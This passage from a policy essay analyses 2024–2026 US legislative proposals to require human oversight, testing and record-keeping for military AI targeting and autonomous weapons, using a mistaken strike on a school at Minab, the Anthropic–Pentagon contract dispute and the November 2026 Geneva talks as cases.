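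Losing the data platform may do as much lasting damage as the staff cuts. A civilian-harm database might not have contained the 2019 note, but it would have let the Pentagon see whether old data kept causing such incidents. The law still requires the Pentagon to run its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, but a centre with hardly any staff can formally meet much of that requirement.

In September the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher, told its members, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She asked whether someone supervising several AI systems could recognise a bad recommendation in time to stop it. She wanted the military to test this under realistic time pressure and to keep records that let investigators trace a decision.

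The commission opened with a story from Kirkuk, Iraq, where in 2004 an American squad leader, Nick Ellison, met two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He saw panic in one man's face and told his soldiers not to shoot. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. Ellison had seconds to decide, less time than many of the people who approve targets on a screen, but he could see the man's panic, which would not have been in any file. A reviewer at Central Command who had only the database to read would have gained little from more time.

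Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, warned that small changes in the data can greatly alter a statistical AI system's recommendations, and that investigators may be unable to reconstruct why. Minab seems to have been a different kind of failure. If the officials are right, investigators could trace the error to one wrong entry and one note in the wrong system, but secrecy kept the explanation from Congress.

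Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed that the Pentagon's annual report on civilian casualties should record whether AI played a part in each incident. This would take little effort, and no one now reports the information regularly. But readers would learn little from a yes or no once nearly every strike passes through Maven. A more useful entry would record what the software recommended, how old its information was and who checked it against another source.

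Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace asked how far, if at all, the Pentagon was verifying the accuracy of its thousands of strikes. The world learned about the school because more than 100 children died there, reporters could find its website, and satellite companies sold pictures of its playground. A mistaken strike on a warehouse with two night watchmen inside would probably not get the same attention. Without routine checks of ordinary strikes, neither Hegseth nor Congress can know whether Minab was a rare mistake or one of many in the same database.

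## Attempts to write oversight of military AI into law, 2024–2026

On 10 June 2026, a little over three months after the Minab strike, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft law that would regulate autonomous weapons and the AI that helps choose targets. The draft is part of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2027, the annual law that sets defence policy and authorises spending. Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026) reported that the committee approved the whole bill by 18 votes to 9.

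Earlier acts had mostly given the Pentagon planning tasks. The one Congress passed in December 2024 included a statement of policy that AI should not weaken human control over nuclear weapons. The next year's act required the Pentagon to set up a committee of senior officials on advanced AI and to write a common method for assessing its models, according to LawAI, a legal research group. None of these provisions limited what a commander could do with a weapon or a targeting program.

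The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) traces most of the new draft to a bill by Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, whose text the Republican majority accepted. Other parts come from Senator Mark Kelly, a former Navy combat pilot. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes his contribution as an attempt to require "ultimate human responsibility" in the use of force.

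### What the Senate draft requires

Section 1647 of U.S. *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) covers lethal autonomous weapons and AI that helps the armed forces confirm a target, decide whether to attack it, locate it during an attack or work out how to strike it. This would be a large change, because Directive 3000.09 leaves out most such software.

The draft would probably cover Maven, but it exempts "systems that are not weapon systems", and a Pentagon lawyer could argue that Maven is therefore exempt. That reading would leave almost nothing in the category of targeting software, so the committee probably did not intend it, and Congress could remove the doubt by adding one sentence.

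Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon during its mission, and commanders would have to be able to stop it at every stage. They would also need a way to take manual control if an enemy jammed or deceived it. Each duty would apply only "when appropriate given system design" and "to the maximum extent practicable". If engineers build a missile with no radio link after launch, the Pentagon could argue that a means of stopping it is not appropriate. This exception keeps useful weapons legal, but it makes commanders' control depend on how a weapon is designed.

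Kelly's phrase has a similar limit. His bill, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), defines ultimate human responsibility as a commander's ability to understand and stop the weapon, and the committee kept that approach. The definition does not require anyone to look closely at a particular target.

Operators would also have to receive enough information about a weapon's status and "decision logic" to understand and control it. The forces would keep records of the data behind each choice of target, the software's logic and the operator's actions. If those records included times, a reviewer could calculate how long officers spent on each approval. For Lavender, the only public source for that figure is the accounts of unnamed officers.

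The draft would create a central repository of incidents, modelled on the systems pilots and airlines use to report safety problems. Units would report malfunctions and any case in which software chose a target against the commander's intent, even if nobody fired. Near misses matter because they should be much more common than disasters. If operators catch nine wrong recommendations for every one that gets through, the repository will contain nine near misses for each mistaken strike.

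Rocco welcomed the repository on behalf of an advocacy group in *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*. The Pentagon would run the repository, however. Until 2037, Congress would get an annual report on how the department was carrying out the section, but the draft does not specify that the report must include the incidents.

### Who would do the reviewing and testing

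The Senate draft would replace the directive's three approvals with a decision by one official, the under secretary for research and engineering or someone else the defence secretary designates, after consulting the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The under secretary's main job is to develop new technology. The Arms Control Association describes the draft as codifying the existing review, but the draft would codify most of the review's criteria and not the three approvals. The Pentagon could keep those approvals as its own policy.

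The draft is stricter than the directive in other ways. Reviews would start before engineers build a prototype. Systems that the Pentagon exempted under the old rules would also need a review, unless they fit a new exception.

Each approval would last three years and cover any "substantially similar variant". If a supplier updated its software every month, 36 versions could operate under one approval, if officials judged each similar enough. The draft partly addresses this by requiring further tests after changes, but the testing office would decide how much testing to do.

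The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation runs this office and works for the defence secretary, not for the services that want the weapons. The director would have to make sure each system works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it. But Hegseth cut the office's staff by roughly half in 2025, and the Arms Control Association points out that the Pentagon's budget request for 2027 would cut its funding by two-thirds.

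If the office keeps a third of its budget and has to cover 50% more programmes, it will have about 22% as much to spend on each as before. The draft allows the director to act through a "designee", so an office that short of money might well delegate the work to the services' own testers, who are less independent of the people buying the weapon.

### The ban on nuclear launch decisions

The draft forbids the Pentagon from using AI "for the decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", unless another statute allows it. Members of both parties proposed a similar ban in 2023.

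A statutory ban on autonomous nuclear launch would change little at first. Since 2022 American policy has been to keep a person in the loop for every action critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, also agreed that people should control that decision. But a later president could not drop a statutory ban without going to Congress.

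But the ban is narrower than the policy because it does not cover informing the president. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a separate ban on using AI to select nuclear targets, but the committee did not include it. Under the draft, software could rank the targets and prepare the options, and a president with a few minutes to choose would probably pick one of them. This would meet the draft's requirement that the president make the decision himself, even though software had determined his options.

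### Checking targets against a source that is not AI

On 16 July 2026 Representative Don Beyer, a Democrat, introduced the *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives, with Tom Barrett, a Republican, among the co-sponsors. Barrett's *Barrett, Beyer, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Bill To Require Human Oversight* (2026) presents the bill as guaranteeing that a person will supervise or make the decision whenever the armed forces use an AI-enabled weapon to kill deliberately.

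The bill would require the Pentagon to identify the people responsible for authorising, supervising and ending any use of force involving an autonomous weapon or an "artificial intelligence-enabled system". The Pentagon would also have to ensure human oversight or approval of any decision to use the system to kill. The bill exempts missile defences and similar systems.

The bill's most unusual rule would require a commander or operator, for five years after the bill became law, to verify every target "using a secondary source or data that is not exclusively generated by artificial intelligence". The sponsors probably had in mind a case where software marks a house as a weapons store and an analyst checks it against a photograph or an informant's report. The time limit would let Congress reconsider the rule once it knows how reliable the software is.

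The bill's wording does not guarantee an independent check. People entered the old label for the school at Minab in the military's main database, so an officer who looked the site up there could claim to have verified it against data that no AI had produced. "Secondary source" could also be read more strictly, as a source other than the one the software used, but the bill does not define the term. The bill is meant to catch AI errors, but the Minab error came from a human record that both the software and its reviewers used.

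The bill would be stronger if it required evidence that did not come from the database behind the recommendation and, for a building near homes or schools, was no older than, say, a year. It also leaves "artificial intelligence-enabled system" undefined, and a definition could make clear whether Maven counts.

The Pentagon would have to tell Congress within a year how far the new procedures had "prevented or delayed" the use of force. That is reasonable to ask, but a single total could mislead, because it would count a stopped strike on a school together with an enemy launcher that escaped while an officer waited for a photograph. To judge whether the rule was working, Congress would need separate counts of mistaken strikes prevented and valid targets lost.

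### The provisions and the Minab strike

None of these provisions would have been certain to save the school. The table lists what each might have done if the officials' account of the strike is right.

| Provision | What it might have caught | What it would have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision and termination | Nothing, since the missiles hit the building the planners had chosen | Nobody knew there was a reason to stop them |
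| Information for operators | An old label, if the display showed its age | The draft does not mention the age of data |
| Records of target selection | The route by which the old label reached the target list | The strike itself, since investigators read records afterwards |
| Realistic testing | Staff who expected Maven to notice old data, if testers planted some | The wrong entry for this particular school |
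| Incident repository | A pattern of similar near misses, if units had reported any | A first mistake, or one that staff blamed on the database alone |
| Ban on AI nuclear launch | Nothing | Everything, as the weapons were conventional |
| Non-AI verification in the House bill | The school, if an analyst had used a recent image or its website | The school, if an analyst had used the main database |

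The Senate draft sorts targeting software into two risk classes by what would happen "should the system fail to act as designed", and the higher class faces the full set of tests. But Maven seems to have worked as designed at Minab, where it processed the file that staff gave it. Testers who only look for malfunctions could pass a program that reliably turns bad data into targets.

Section 1648, a less prominent part of the bill, comes closer to addressing the original mistake. It would require the Pentagon to publish a new data strategy by September 2027 and a plan for carrying it out three months later. The strategy would have to explain how staff will find and share data across systems and classification levels, including with the intelligence agencies. If such a plan worked, it might have brought the 2019 note about the Minab school into the targeting database, but publishing a strategy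 would not itself correct the records.

Section 1649 addresses the problem of officers who trusted Maven too much. It requires a study of how AI affects military skills, which must examine overreliance and misplaced confidence in software. The study could include controlled experiments comparing personnel with and without AI. Armies seldom publish such experiments, but the defence committees in Congress would receive the results.

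The biggest weakness of section 1647 is in its closing lines, under which nothing in the section should prevent "the rapid development and deployment" of AI-based capabilities in a crisis, conflict or war. Courts might treat this as a guide to interpreting the rest of the section rather than as an exemption. But Minab happened on the first day of a war, and a command in a hurry would have an obvious argument for postponing the reviews.

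Section 1647 also would not bring back the civilian-harm specialists. Another part of the bill calls for a report on the Pentagon's progress in carrying out its instruction on civilian harm, which could at least show Congress how few specialists are left.

### The state of the 2027 bill

The House Armed Services Committee had approved its own version on 4 June, after long arguments about the Iran war (Roll Call, *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee*, 2026). The House version requires updates to policy on AI and autonomous weapons, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*. This leaves more of the policy's content to the Pentagon than the Senate's detailed rules do.

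Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, sees both versions as attempts to check the Pentagon, with the House version friendlier to industry and the Senate version more rigid. She notes that the Senate version restricts some officials' travel until they meet objectives set by Congress. The penalty is crude, but officials notice it. Section 1647 has no such penalty, so an official who ignored its requirements might face little more than difficult questions at a hearing.

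After the November elections, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the bill's future as uncertain. The hardest dispute was over total spending, followed by how Congress should respond to possible new strikes on Iran. Senator Tim Kaine expected the policy bill and the defence spending bill to "get resolved at the same time", according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. On 28 November, Huber wrote in *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?* (2026) that Congress was still negotiating the final text.

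The negotiators could keep section 1647, weaken it or drop it. They may drop even a provision that both chambers support. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform* reported that the House committee's chairman, Mike Rogers, doubted the final act would include major reforms letting the forces repair their own equipment, although both versions included them. If Congress doesn't pass a final act before the new members take their seats in January, both drafts lapse. The Democrats who will then control the committees wrote much of the Senate text, so they would probably try again, but they would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

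### The Pentagon's case for speed

In January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy based on the view that slow adoption is more dangerous than imperfect software. In it he told officials to make new commercial models available to the forces within 30 days of public release. One argument for speed is that drone crews in Ukraine and Russia change their software and tactics within weeks, so a weapon that waits months for approval may be obsolete when it arrives. Soldiers also die when defences against drones come late. A statute is much harder to change than a directive, so a definition that Congress writes into law could be hard to fix if it no longer makes sense two years later.

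Many in Congress share this impatience. The Senate draft makes it policy to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI and describes its rules as temporary until the technology matures. In November, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticized the "lagging pace" at which the Pentagon buys innovative technology.

The argument is strong for weapons that face a fast-changing enemy, such as drones under jamming, but much weaker for a list of buildings that planners have had on file for years. A law could allow quick updates to drones and still require a new review of the buildings. The Senate section and the Human Authority bill both exempt many defensive systems but do not otherwise distinguish between fixed and moving targets.

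The planned command for autonomous warfare would also bring speed, since one commander could train units, write doctrine and press for common equipment. In the spring Hegseth told a House committee that the military would soon have a "sub-unified command", according to Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*. Such a command sits beneath an existing combatant command. By autumn he wanted a full combatant command, whose four-star head would report directly to him.

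In June, senators included a similar proposal, a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command, in their draft bill. Breaking Defense reported that the bill would create the command, while Inside Unmanned Systems reported that it would only permit the Pentagon to create one.

A single command would give the defence secretary one officer to question about autonomous weapons and one set of records to inspect. It would also put most of the experts inside the organisation that wants to use the weapons. To avoid the dependence that weakened the civilian office for special operations, Congress could protect the testing office's budget before it creates the command.

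Congress will also influence the programme through funding. The administration asked for $53.6 billion to expand drone production through reconciliation, a budget procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority without a filibuster. Democrats are about to take control of both chambers, so the administration will soon need their agreement to use it. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reported that Senate appropriators had put $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone defences in the ordinary spending bill. The difference between those sums could affect how many autonomous weapons the forces have in 2028 more than any definition of human judgment.

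### Anthropic's refusal

The Senate's interest in these rules came partly from a dispute over Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon, which was worth up to $200 million. The company's model, Claude, was in use on classified networks. Anthropic's terms prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, but in his January strategy, Hegseth told officials to write AI contracts that allowed "any lawful use".

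In late February Hegseth gave Anthropic a deadline to accept those terms. The Pentagon said it did not plan either of the uses the company forbade, but would not let a supplier decide which lawful operations it could carry out. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth declared it a supply-chain risk. That label is mainly for keeping out suppliers through which an enemy might spy on or sabotage military systems.

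Anthropic sued, and the first rulings differed. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures. She found that officials had probably punished the company for criticising them in public, which the First Amendment forbids, and noted that the Pentagon was free to stop using Claude. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation under another statute while it considered the case. It gave more weight to the government's control over its AI suppliers in wartime than to the company's financial losses. Both rulings were provisional, and neither decided who should set limits on military AI.

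One argument for letting a supplier refuse a military use is that it knows its own product. Anthropic had tested Claude far more than any minister could, so it was well placed to judge whether the model was reliable enough to choose targets. It was also outside the chain of command, and it gave its warning before anyone used the model to choose targets. If the government can ruin a company for giving such a warning, other suppliers will learn not to give one.

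The opposing argument is that these decisions should be made by people who answer to voters. Nobody elected Amodei, and he cannot read the intelligence that a president uses to decide whether an operation is necessary. A company also has commercial reasons for what it permits and forbids. Another firm might write terms that suited a foreign government, or threaten to withdraw its software during a war to change a policy its owners disliked. Even people who approve of Anthropic's two limits have reason to object to companies having this power.

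Whether the refusal took power from elected leaders depends largely on how easily they could replace Claude. A president who can buy a similar model elsewhere keeps every option he had, and OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon almost immediately. But the war with Iran began the day after Trump's order, when Claude was apparently still in use in Maven, and removing a model from software that thousands of people use takes months. If only one company could supply a model the forces needed, its terms of service would start to resemble a veto. In that case, the contract should guarantee continued service for a fixed period while the government looks for a replacement.

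Anthropic's limits would not have prevented the strike at Minab. People approved the target, so no fully autonomous weapon was involved.

Anthropic's refusal had more influence as a public warning. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) links the dispute to the Senate draft, which restricts the same two uses. Gizmodo's *Democrats Want a Military AI Restriction Law Following Anthropic's Pentagon Fallout* connects it to a bill by Senator Adam Schiff, which would give a human commander the final say and protect whistleblowers. The Senate draft sets weaker limits than Anthropic did, because it allows autonomous weapons to kill if their use involves "appropriate levels of human judgment" and allows surveillance that other laws permit. But if Congress passes the draft, voters will be able to hold legislators responsible for the rule.

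### The Geneva mandate of November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. At a review conference in Geneva in November 2026, its members gave a group of government experts two years to develop an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons.

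The conference did not decide whether the instrument would be binding. The experts will recommend a legal form, which could be a new protocol to the convention or something weaker. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", according to Anews, although António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had not ordered negotiations on a treaty, which 163 states had supported in a UN vote the month before.

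The states whose support matters most are the least enthusiastic about new international law on autonomous weapons. Russia has long argued that existing law is sufficient. The United States promoted voluntary principles under Biden, but in 2025 it joined Russia in voting against a UN resolution on these weapons. India has called a binding treaty premature. China has spoken in favour of a ban, but only on weapons that nobody can stop once they start and that change their own behaviour. This definition is so narrow that China could probably keep everything it is building. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons works by consensus, so any one of these governments can block a protocol.

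The other states could write a treaty by themselves, as they did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch told Common Dreams that major powers eventually respect such norms even when they reject the treaty. The United States supports her claim in part, since it gave up most uses of landmines for years without joining the treaty. But it sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023, and in 2025 Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states moved to leave the landmine treaty because they feared Russia. A norm against autonomous weapons would offer little protection if countries abandoned it when they felt threatened, because that is mainly when they want these weapons.

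A binding treaty would also be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missile silos from satellite photographs, but they cannot tell from the outside whether a drone needs an operator's approval to attack. For a drone that can work with or without approval, such as Anduril's Altius, they would need the software, the operating rules and the records of past missions, which few governments would give to foreign inspectors.

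Each government would therefore have to check its own weapons, through legal reviews, tests and records like those in the Senate draft. A defence minister could still cite a treaty when refusing a weapon that the generals wanted, and a legislature could demand proof that the forces were complying with it. But the treaty would probably not apply to a strike like the one on Minab, where officers approved the software's recommendation.
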